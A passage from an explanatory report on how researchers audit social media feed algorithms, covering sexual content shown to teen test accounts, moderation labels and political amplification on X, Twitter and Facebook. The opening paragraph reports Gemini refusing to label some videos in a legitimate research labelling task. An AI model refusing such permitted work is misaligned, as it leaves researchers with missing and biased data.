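Saffari and Pierri's percentages are rough. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label a sample of the videos, and it agreed only moderately with human labellers on whether a video was harmful (kappa 0.42). Gemini also refused to label about 4.8% of the videos from nudity searches, compared with 1.1% overall, so the most explicit videos were the most likely to be missing. It received only eight evenly spaced frames per video, which can miss brief nudity. Edelson found dozens of Reels that show the creator undressed for about a second and invite viewers to pause at the right moment. Eight frames from a 30-second video would catch a one-second shot only about a quarter of the time.

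Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, used human labellers instead. They ran 20 accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram with stated ages of 13 and 18. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2025, so the feeds date from that year or before. During passive scrolling, the younger accounts got more harmful videos on all three platforms. On YouTube, for example, 15% of the videos shown to the 13-year-old accounts were harmful, compared with 8.2% for the 18-year-old accounts.

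We can learn little about sexual content from that headline. The closest category, "sensitive and mature themes", also covers car crashes and animal cruelty. On Instagram, it made up 3.8% of videos for the 13-year-olds and 5.0% for the 18-year-olds, the reverse of the overall pattern. Each test used only two accounts per age, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Undressed pictures against a baseline

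The non-profit AlgorithmWatch did have a baseline when it studied Instagram in 2020, before LLM-driven rankers. It used real volunteers, who installed a browser add-on and followed professional creators in fields such as food, travel and fitness. The add-on recorded the top of each volunteer's feed between 31 January and 20 May. *Undress or fail* (Schacht, 2020) compared these records with the baseline, which was everything the same creators had posted.

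| Kind of picture | Share of posts made | Share of posts seen | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racy, by Google's classifier | 38.5% | 48.3% | +25% |
| Women in bikinis or underwear | 13.3% | 20.8% | +56% |
| Bare-chested men or bodybuilders | 7.0% | 9.5% | +35% |

This is evidence of amplification, but the statistical test overstated its certainty. It treated all 2,924 appearances as independent, although many were repeats of the same posts and a few volunteers supplied most of the records. If one of those volunteers followed mostly swimwear models, the pooled share would rise even if the ranking were neutral. Schacht therefore also checked each volunteer separately, and about a third didn't fit the pattern.

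Facebook, as Meta was then called, said that Instagram ranks posts by each user's interests, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". Both this statement and the finding could be correct, because a ranker that only predicts likes will favour swimwear if people like it. Kayser-Bril's article *Undress or fail* also cites a 2015 Facebook patent that lists "state of undress" among possible inputs to an engagement score. The patent shows that engineers considered the idea, but it doesn't show that Instagram used it.

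### Which control accounts are missing?

A test account that watches only sexual videos to the end signals a preference for them. To find out whether the ranker itself favours these videos, an auditor needs other accounts that each differ from the first in one respect.

| Control account | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Same viewing, adult birth date | Whether the platform protects minors |
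| Same age, watches every video for the same time | How much the viewing habit adds |
| Same age, finishes cooking videos instead | Whether sexual interest has a stronger effect than an ordinary one |

Suppose sexual videos make up 2% of the feed of an account that watches everything equally, and 20% of the feed of an account that watches sexual videos to the end. If cooking videos rise from 3% to 30% for an account that does the same with cooking, both shares have grown tenfold. The ranker isn't amplifying sexual videos more than cooking videos, though the first feed may still be unfit for a child. If sexual videos had risen to 40%, the ranker would be amplifying them more than cooking videos. Testing several ordinary interests would guard against a poor choice of comparison.

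An auditor can isolate the effect of stated age by randomising the birth date, as Morosini and colleagues did on X. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) uses data from a 2023 experiment that varied several traits at once, with 396 profiles spread over 12 combinations of age or mental health, gender and race.

### Illegal images, distress and false ages

Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, and a research purpose may be no defence. Software that saves every post could store such an image before anyone notices, and uploading the file to a commercial language model for labelling could create a further legal problem. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) reports more than 300 such ads on Meta's platforms in one year. Edelson kept seeing videos that weren't illegal abuse material but appeared to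 sexualise young girls, and warned other researchers that she had been unprepared for them. Auditors should settle the legal and reporting arrangements before they start, and save post identifiers instead of videos where they can.

The work can also harm the people who do it. Four of Accountable Tech's five young testers had distressing experiences.

A platform that estimates age from behaviour may infer that an account registered to a 13-year-old belongs to an adult, and relax its filters. Many real children also claim to be adults, and tests that use accounts registered as minors don't show what those children see. Stricter age checks could further complicate comparisons between child and adult test accounts, because the adult account might have to prove its age while the child account would not.

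### When platforms hide too much

An audit should count lawful posts that lose reach as well as sexual posts that get through. Otherwise, a platform can get a perfect result by hiding every picture with bare skin, including classical paintings and images in breast-cancer advice.

This is unusually easy on Bluesky because it publishes its moderation labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) covers 10.7 million labels on posts from 2025, including 7.4 million for "porn" and 2.2 million for "sexual". Half the labels in each of these two groups appeared within about six seconds, so software almost certainly applied them. By default, Bluesky hides posts labelled "porn", puts a warning on "sexual" ones and shows "nudity".

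Bluesky has a separate label for sexual themes in art. According to its 2024 moderation report, it applied this label mostly after users appealed against mistakes by its automated systems. In 2025, the median delay between a post and this label was 10.8 days. An artist who wins an appeal that late has probably lost most of the post's audience.

Singh and colleagues checked 111 "porn" posts by hand and judged every one unsafe, but they counted a post as unsafe if it deserved any harm label, including "nudity". If Bluesky had wrongly hidden an artistic nude as porn, their check could therefore have counted that decision as correct.

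LGBTQ creators have long complained of similar mistakes. *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) recounts how YouTubers sued the company, saying that it restricted their videos unfairly. It also describes how videos with words like "gay" lost advertising. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a hypothetical image filter and asked whose norms had defined "sexually explicit". *Lost in Moderation* (2025) offers some support for the complaints. It tested five commercial moderation tools and found that they tend to flag harmless descriptive posts containing words like "gays", though as hate speech rather than sexual content. None of these papers measures the error rate of a particular platform's sexual-content filter.

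Gender and body shape can matter too. Kayser-Bril found that Google's image classifier applied the label "beauty" only to women. If a classifier rated the same swimsuit as more sexual on a larger body, larger women would lose reach despite following the same rules. Auditors should measure false positives separately for each group, as they should for each language.

The ranker can suppress lawful posts even if no moderation label is attached to them, so correcting the labels wouldn't fix the problem. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) points out that the ranker may learn to suppress LGBTQ creators' posts because similar posts drew hostile reactions.

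### Separating the label from the ranking

On X, Grok labels posts and Phoenix predicts reactions, so a post's reach can change while its score stays the same. Imagine a swimwear photo that would get 2,000 views from followers and 8,000 from strangers. If Grok labels it sexual and a rule removes it from strangers' recommendations, it gets only the 2,000. If an update to Grok then removes the label, the photo's reach rises from 2,000 to 10,000 views without any change to Phoenix. Filtering can also help other sexual posts, because suggestive posts just below the cutoff move up when explicit ones are removed.

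An auditor with platform records can separate the two causes by replaying the same candidate pools with each combination of old and new labeller and ranker. The table shows the share of sexual posts in the final feed for an invented case in which the company has updated both.

| | Old labeller | New labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranker | 4% | 2% |
| New ranker | 6% | 3% |

The new ranker shows 50% more sexual posts than the old one, whichever labeller is used to count them. But because the new labeller counts fewer posts as sexual, an outside observer would see the share fall from 4% to 3% and conclude that the feed had improved. If the company later went back to the old labeller, the measured share would jump to 6%.

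Without those records, an auditor can look for sharp cutoffs. Bluesky's published labeling rules use scores from a commercial image classifier, and Singh and colleagues reproduced 92.6% of the labels in a sample by running the rules. The rules ignore some underwear pictures that score below 0.98. An auditor could compare the likes on pictures scoring just below and just above that cutoff. The pictures should be nearly alike apart from the label, so a sudden drop in likes at the cutoff would estimate the label's effect.

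Labelling and ranking are less separate on X. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale notes that Grox, the service that runs Grok's labelling, also scores replies for ranking. Labels can also affect the main ranker, Phoenix, over time, because X trains it on reactions and a post that few people see collects few of them. Auditors who want to isolate a label's effect should therefore measure it soon after the label changes.

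## What can be learned from the feeds of real users?

Real users have friends, years of history on the platform and opinions that a feed could change, all of which test accounts lack. To study real users, researchers need access to their feeds, and several teams have gained it without the platform's help.

### Recording, reordering and switching

In data donation, users give researchers a record of what their feeds showed them. They can request a copy of their data from the platform, delete anything too private and upload the rest. These files often list what the user watched or liked, but not every post the feed showed or the order of the posts. Researchers therefore often ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can read the pages open in the browser, as AlgorithmWatch did for its study of Instagram. An extension can collect the same person's ranked and chronological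 feeds at almost the same moment, so the person's history and the day's news can't explain the difference between them.

An extension can also reorder the posts a platform sends before the user sees them, so researchers can randomly give some users a different feed. If the platform already offers two feeds, researchers don't need software and can pay a random half of the participants to use one feed and the rest to use the other. Random assignment lets researchers measure how a feed affects its readers, which they can't do by only recording what people see.

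### What the ranker picks and what users want

Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Their browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed while hiding the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

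Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far ratings typically spread around their average. They also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). Among political tweets alone, the gap in expressed anger was 0.75 SD.

Participants were slightly more interested in seeing more tweets like the ranked ones overall (0.06 SD), but less interested when the tweets were political (−0.18 SD). Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent is a poor guide to whether they want its political tweets.

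Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so a platform that gave people what they asked for might leave much of the hostility in place. The results improved when the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility. They had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's ranker, so a platform that could choose from all its candidate tweets might do better.

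Rating tweets one at a time may also miss part of what people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their feeds as a whole, considering qualities that a single post can't have, such as a balance of perspectives.

### Replies and outrage bait

A feed could drift from what users want if they reply mostly to posts that annoy them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined this possibility on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024, before X released Phoenix, 715 American users installed an extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. They also completed a survey about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and the researchers scored posts for the same values.

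Posts from the accounts people followed generally matched their values, but the posts X amplified tended to clash with them. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers report that X was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

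People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but their replies often went to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the amplified posts resembled the ones people replied to. A large weight on replies could produce this pattern. X's August 2026 code gives a reply ten times the weight of a like. If all other interactions had the same weight as a like, and the ranker predicted that replies would stay at 6.8% of interactions, replies would supply about 42% of the total score (68 ÷ 161.2).

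The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because nobody randomly changed how often people replied. It is unclear why the amplified posts were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. In their own article, the researchers point to Democrats' habit of replying to posts they object to, but Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that a larger supply of right-wing posts on X could also be responsible. The difference may also be small despite the large ratio. For example, misalignment of 0.02 for one party and 0.08 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be low for both.

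The study measured whether posts clashed with readers' values, not whether they were angry or intended to provoke, though headlines described the misaligned posts as "ragebait" and "outrage". A gentle post about the comforts of tradition would count as misaligned for a reader who cares little about tradition. The feeds from 2023 are better evidence on anger because participants rated the emotion in each tweet.

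X may since have changed this. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026 and confirmed that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait. Bier said that a month earlier X had given the reply forecast a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost may be the bonus for mutual followers in the August code. Testing Bier's claim would require new recordings from users' feeds.

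*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), another study of X, reports that engagement-ranked feeds prioritise individualistic values. This can be consistent with the extra reach that Epstein and colleagues found for tradition and rule-following, because the 2025 study measured how strongly each value appeared in the ranked feed, while Epstein and colleagues measured which posts gained from the ranking. A feed can be full of posts about personal success and still contain more posts about tradition than its baseline. Participants in the 2025 study also had a language model reorder their feeds by the values they chose, and the new order did not correlate with X's.

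### Reordering hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts change people's attitudes over several days, which neither recording study could show. They changed how many hostile posts people saw. The 1,256 people who completed the ten-day experiment were American Democrats and Republicans recruited between 7 July and 14 August 2024.

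Each time a participant opened the For You feed, an extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server returned the feed in a new order about three seconds later. The extension thus acted as a small LLM-driven ranker, using a language model's labels to reorder the feed that X had already ranked.

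The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group, cutting their exposure to such posts by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts to another group's feeds, raising their exposure by 23%. The researchers took the added posts from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's candidate pool.

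Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, those shown fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those shown more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Participants also rated their anger while scrolling. These ratings fell by about 5 points out of 100 among those shown fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those shown more. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody checked whether the change in warmth lasted after that.

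These results show that hostile posts affect people, but not that X amplifies them, since the experiment had no chronological baseline. The researchers think X probably amplifies them, because political posts got more engagement than other posts. However, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so an engagement ranker might favour political posts in general rather than hostile ones in particular.

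### Paying people to switch feeds

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's feed as the company had built it. The experiment ran between July and September 2023, about a year before Musk endorsed Donald Trump, and used the ranker X had at the time. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers asked participants which feed they already used, then randomly assigned them to the For You feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

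The study was in effect two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed had to switch the ranker on, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed had to switch it off. The table gives the effects of switching in standard deviations, compared with people who didn't have to switch. For political views, a positive number means a more conservative position, or a more pro-Kremlin one on Ukraine.

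| Outcome | Switching the ranker on | 95% confidence interval | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All political views combined | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | +0.04 |
| Investigations into Trump | +0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | +0.01 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.06 |

A shift of 0.12 SD on the combined index would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People who switched the ranker on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

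Switching the ranker off had no statistically significant effects. The estimate for the combined index was precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 SD. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues' result is compatible with these findings, because their extension removed nearly all hostile posts, which may be a much larger change than switching feeds.

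To find out what the ranker was promoting, Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. It collected data from 784 people before the experiment and 599 afterwards. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed amplified conservative posts by about 20% and liberal ones by 3%. It amplified posts from political activists by 27% and reduced posts from news organisations by 58%. Morosini and colleagues measured a similar rightward tilt with agent-run accounts in November 2024, which is some reassurance about their method, although the two teams labelled posts differently.

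Even so, liberal posts made up 33% of the ranked feed and conservative posts only 17%, probably because Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the sample by about two to one. A conservative could truthfully complain of seeing more liberal posts than conservative ones, even though the ranker favoured conservative posts.

#### Why switching off did so little

The researchers suspect that the ranked feed affects people partly by changing whom they follow. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched the ranker on became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, but no more likely to follow a liberal one. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in those of people who had never switched. The confidence interval for that difference is wide, from 2.6 to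 15.5 points, but the direction matches Lum and Lazovich's toy model.

If this explanation is correct, people who switch the ranker off still see the accounts it led them to follow, so they have little reason to change their views back. It could also help explain why Meta's 2020 election experiments, which switched rankers off, found no political effects.

The researchers randomised which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed, so they can't be sure that new follows changed anyone's views. No participant switched both ways, but a future team could turn the ranker on for seven weeks, turn it off again and survey people some months later. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to the ranked one than other users would. They were slightly older and more educated, and they used X more. Adjusting for such traits left the results intact, but the researchers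 couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones such as a desire for control.

#### Did people keep to their feeds?

People paid to use a feed may not use it. In the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The extension recorded 89% on the correct feed, but it only covered volunteers, and only when they ran it.

The main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. This keeps the comparison fair but understates the effect of using the feed. If 85% of each group complied and everyone else used the other feed, use would differ between the groups by 70 percentage points, and an estimated effect of 0.12 would become about 0.17 (0.12 divided by 0.7). Gauthier and colleagues made a correction of this kind and describe the results as very similar.

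Dropouts could also distort the comparison. The paper reports that 21.8% of participants dropped out, but it also reports a fall from 6,043 people to 4,965, which is 17.8%. The higher figure may include people who were assigned a feed but never finished the first survey. The dropout rate was almost identical for the two feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to switch feeds than among those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%).

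Gauthier and colleagues used Lee bounds to estimate how much uneven dropout could have changed their results. If one group kept a larger share of its members, they removed its most conservative respondents until the shares were equal, then recalculated the effect. They then repeated the calculation, removing the group's least conservative respondents instead. The two results give a lower and an upper limit for the effect among people who would have stayed in the study whichever group they were in. They conclude that dropouts don't explain their findings.

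### What public counts can show

X displays each post's views, likes and reposts, so outsiders can compare politicians without recruiting users. Claims about X's political bias often seem to rest on these counts. In *Can’t Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, Schneider (2025) claimed on behalf of the Media Research Center, a conservative American watchdog, that X was still boosting Democrats in Congress at the expense of Republicans.

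However, the group's similar reports don't measure reach. Media Research Center's *Sen. J.D. Vance* explains that the 2024 reports on members of Congress used scores from Grok, X's chatbot, for "mass appeal", "reputation", "toxicity" and keeping followers. The Western Journal reports average scores of 82.4 for Senate Democrats and 66.8 for Senate Republicans. For a September 2025 report on news outlets, the Media Research Center (2025) asked Grok to rate each outlet three times and to supply the weights for combining the ratings. Averaging several answers reduces random variation, but not an error that Grok makes every time. A chatbot's rating of an outlet's reputation may reflect what its training data contained about the outlet, and the group doesn't describe checking the ratings against the number of people who saw the posts.

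Real counts gave the opposite impression. Harwell and Merrill's *On Elon Musk's X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear*, published shortly before the 2024 election, analysed the 100 congressional accounts that posted most, split equally between the parties. Republicans posted more, gained more followers and went viral more often.

That result doesn't isolate the ranker's effect either. Suppose each post reaches one in ten of its author's followers, regardless of party. A Republican with 400,000 followers who posts ten times a day gets 400,000 views a day. A Democrat with 300,000 followers who posts five times gets 150,000. The Republican gets 2.7 times the views, even though the ranker treated every post alike. Quorum's *2025 Congress on X* found that one representative posted 57 times a day, so differences in activity can be very large.

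Dividing views by posts and by followers would make the two politicians equal again but would leave other problems. Many followers may have left the platform, and more from one party than the other. If the ranker helped an account gain followers, dividing by followers also hides that help. And a view count doesn't show whether people saw the post in the For You feed, on the author's page or through a link from another site.

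Comparing an account with its own past avoids some of these difficulties. Pew Research Center (2026) found that posts from US government accounts got far more likes and reposts in the first year of Trump's second term than in Joe Biden's last year. Many of the agencies were the same in both years, but their messages, their audience and X's ranker could all have changed.

Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for a sudden change in the reach of Musk's own account by comparing it with other prominent political accounts between 1 January and 25 October 2024. They found one around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Trump. The Independent puts the number of posts at more than 56,000. The last column of the table divides Musk's growth factor by that of the other accounts. For views, this is 2.38 ÷ 1.57 = 1.52, a rise of 52% relative to the others.

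| Count per post | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's rise relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

The comparison accounts help to rule out general excitement about the election as the whole explanation, but not a surge of interest in Musk, who became a leading figure in the campaign that day and may have gained a larger and keener audience. Adjusting the ranker would produce the same break, and Graham and Andrejevic accept that they can't be certain without access to X's systems.

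Recordings of users' feeds could narrow this down. Piccardi and colleagues' extension was running in participants' browsers that July. If researchers had recordings from before and after the 13th, they could check whether Musk's posts suddenly took up more space in the feeds of people who didn't follow him. Milli and colleagues' data from February 2023 covers an earlier suspected boost. Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers increase the reach of his posts after the Super Bowl that month, and the study found that his account gained more from ranking than any other. The timing makes a deliberate boost more plausible but doesn't prove it.

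### Who and what these studies miss

People who install researchers' software aren't typical users. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Gauthier and colleagues' participants were about 50 on average, and only 13% of those who completed the first survey ran the extension. Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, so their results are weak evidence about people who see hardly any politics. Researchers can give more weight to under-represented groups, but this doesn't help if people who are willing to share their feeds also have unusual habits.

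Most of the recordings come from desktop browsers. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only on the web, which may have changed how they used it. An extension in a desktop browser can't read what appears in a phone app, which is a serious limitation for studying TikTok and Instagram. Donated data files and screen recordings can cover phone use, but the screen recordings may also capture private messages and notifications.

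A feed contains posts by other people, who haven't agreed to take part. Milli and colleagues collected only public tweets. Gauthier and colleagues' extension saved the posts to a file on the participant's computer, and the participant then chose whether to upload it. To protect privacy, the team left the text of the posts out of its published data, so other researchers can't relabel the posts to see whether a different model would change the 20% figure.

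Finding enough suitable participants is harder than paying them. At Gauthier and colleagues' published rates, payments add up to roughly $18,500, before YouGov's fees. Without background data on participants, a simple two-group experiment would need about 1,090 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD. Only about a quarter of the X users in their study started on the chronological feed, so a team would need to recruit roughly 9,000 people to fill both groups from such users. Gauthier and colleagues needed fewer because their data on each participant's background and earlier answers accounted for some of the variation between participants.

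Their design also works only if the platform offers a chronological feed. A video app that mainly shows clips from strangers may have no meaningful equivalent, and a company can remove the option at any time. Researchers could still compare such a feed with what users say they want, or reorder it for randomly chosen users, as Piccardi and colleagues did. Reordering would show what happens when people see fewer posts of a certain kind, but not whether the platform had been showing them too many.

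## What do platforms' own holdout experiments show?

A company can find out what its feed's ranker adds by keeping a holdout group of users without the ranker for years and logging every post that they and all other users see. Twitter has kept such a group since 2016, and Meta ran shorter experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election.

### How a holdout works

When a company introduces a new ranker, it can keep a random sample of accounts, say 1%, on the old feed. It assigns new accounts the same way when they sign up. The company then compares what the held-out group sees with what a random sample of other users sees. Because the assignment is random, the groups start with the same mix of politics, ages and habits, apart from random variation. If right-leaning posts then take up more of one group's feed, the difference between the feeds is the cause.

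Outside observers rarely get evidence as strong as that from a platform's own holdout experiments, because they depend on fake accounts or small groups of volunteers. A platform's logs cover phones as well as browsers, and include people who would never join a study.

Holdout experiments also make it possible to study rare content. Suppose sexual posts make up 0.1% of the old feed and 0.12% of the new one. With 1,000 posts per user and an intra-account correlation of 0.05, the sample-size formula for fake accounts gives about 22,000 users per group. Few outside audits could reach that size, but a 1% holdout on a platform with 100 million users includes one million people.

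### Twitter's chronological holdout

When Twitter introduced its ranker, it left a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological feed. By 2020, this group included nearly two million accounts that were active every day. Huszár and colleagues compared the group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. At the time, more than five years before X released Phoenix, Twitter's ranker used neural networks to predict likes, retweets and replies.

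The researchers counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Some people in the ranked group had switched to newest-first order in the phone app. The researchers kept them in that group, because removing people for a choice they had made would have undone the randomisation. Keeping them probably made the measured effects slightly smaller.

The political analysis covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. All the major parties reached more people in ranked feeds, some more than three times as many. In six of the seven countries, the ranker amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). In Germany, the difference could have been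 due to chance.

A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. If the Canadian Liberals had reached 20% of users with chronological feeds and the Conservatives 10%, those ratios would have raised their reach to 28.6% and 26.7%, leaving the Liberals ahead.

When Huszár and colleagues calculated a ratio for each politician separately, they found no link between party and amplification. Both this and the result for whole parties can be true, because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. For example, two parties might have two politicians each. In chronological feeds, every politician reaches 100 people and no audiences overlap, so each party reaches 200. Ranking doubles every politician's reach to 200. If 150 people see both politicians from one party, that party's reach rises 25%, to 250. If the other party's audiences still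 don't overlap, its reach rises 100%, to 400. The right's advantage could therefore come partly from how the ranker spread right-wing politicians' tweets across users. Counting views as well as reach would help to show how much of it does.

Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than mainstream parties in the same country. But in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation of French Twitter, engagement ranking made far-right MPs' posts appear far more often. Both results can be true, because the simulation used a different ranker and counted how often posts appeared instead of how many people they reached.

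For news, the team studied about 100 million tweets that linked to American outlets, and used two organisations' ratings of those outlets' politics. With ratings from AllSides, Twitter amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, left-wing outlets got noticeably less amplification (10.5%) than most other groups. The two organisations disagree mainly about outlets on the left, which Ad Fontes tends to rate closer to neutral. The left was not amplified more than the right under either set of ratings, but the size of the gap depends on which set is used.

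This is still some of the best evidence that a ranker caused a political skew. Like most comparisons with a chronological feed, though, it doesn't isolate the effect of the order of posts. Twitter also still used algorithms to suggest accounts for the chronological group to follow and to personalise their search results and notifications.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta's experiment took the ranked feed away from people who had used it for years, whereas many people in Twitter's holdout had never had a ranked home feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the Meta experiment, in which consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram got either a chronological feed or the usual ranked one. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and used Meta's rankers of that period.

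The team recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives figures for a related Facebook experiment that removed reshared posts. Of the 14.6 million people who saw the invitation, 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. Participants whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted the results to resemble Facebook's wider population, but weighting can't correct for every difference between volunteers and other people.

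The chronological feed changed what people saw. The table turns the Facebook results round, so that the chronological feed is the baseline.

| Content on Facebook | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From politically like-minded sources | 48.1% | 53.7% | +12% |
| From sources on the other side | 18.7% | 20.7% | +11% |
| From untrustworthy sources | – | – | −41% |
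| Uncivil | – | – | Nearly +100% |

The ranker amplified both political sides about equally, at the expense of sources in the middle. It also showed people less political content overall, unlike the ranker that Morosini and colleagues studied on X in 2024. The chronological feed would have looked much healthier to an auditor who measured only incivility, and much less healthy to one who measured only untrustworthy sources.

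Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes had not changed significantly after three months. The study also measured exposure, and the null result for attitudes doesn't weaken the evidence that the ranker changed exposure.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment with 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. Meta moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down users' feeds, which cut their share from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight political attitudes changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. One reason may be that political content made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed to begin with.

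### The dispute over the Meta studies

Meta changed the ranked feed partway through these experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit misinformation around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November. They argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

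By a rough calculation, the ranker reduced untrustworthy content even if the measures caused the whole 24% drop. If the measures had applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ordinary ranked feed would have contained 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less (0.59 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). If they applied only from 3 November, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the figure is about 32%.

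The true correction could be larger or smaller, because a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The calculation also does not show whether an ordinary ranked feed would have affected attitudes.

Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranker might have produced different results. According to press coverage reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, an editor at *Science*, which published the study, thought no correction was warranted but worried about how people would cite the paper before the 2024 election. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study. The experiment remains a fair comparison of the two feeds people had that autumn, but Bagchi and colleagues' criticism applies to anyone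 who treats it as a description of Facebook's usual feed.

They also point out that although the researchers published their plan in advance, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes were made. A company that knew of a study could improve its feed while the study was running.

Critics also questioned the researchers' independence. Meta paid for the project, but the academics took no money from the company. They had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

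Michael Wagner, a professor who spent more than 500 hours observing the project, called it "independence by permission". He explained why in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run it, but they could not work directly with individual users' raw data. Meta also refused to let them invent changes to the feed. One team asked for data on who followed whom and understood the answer to be no. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that some kind of network data had been available.

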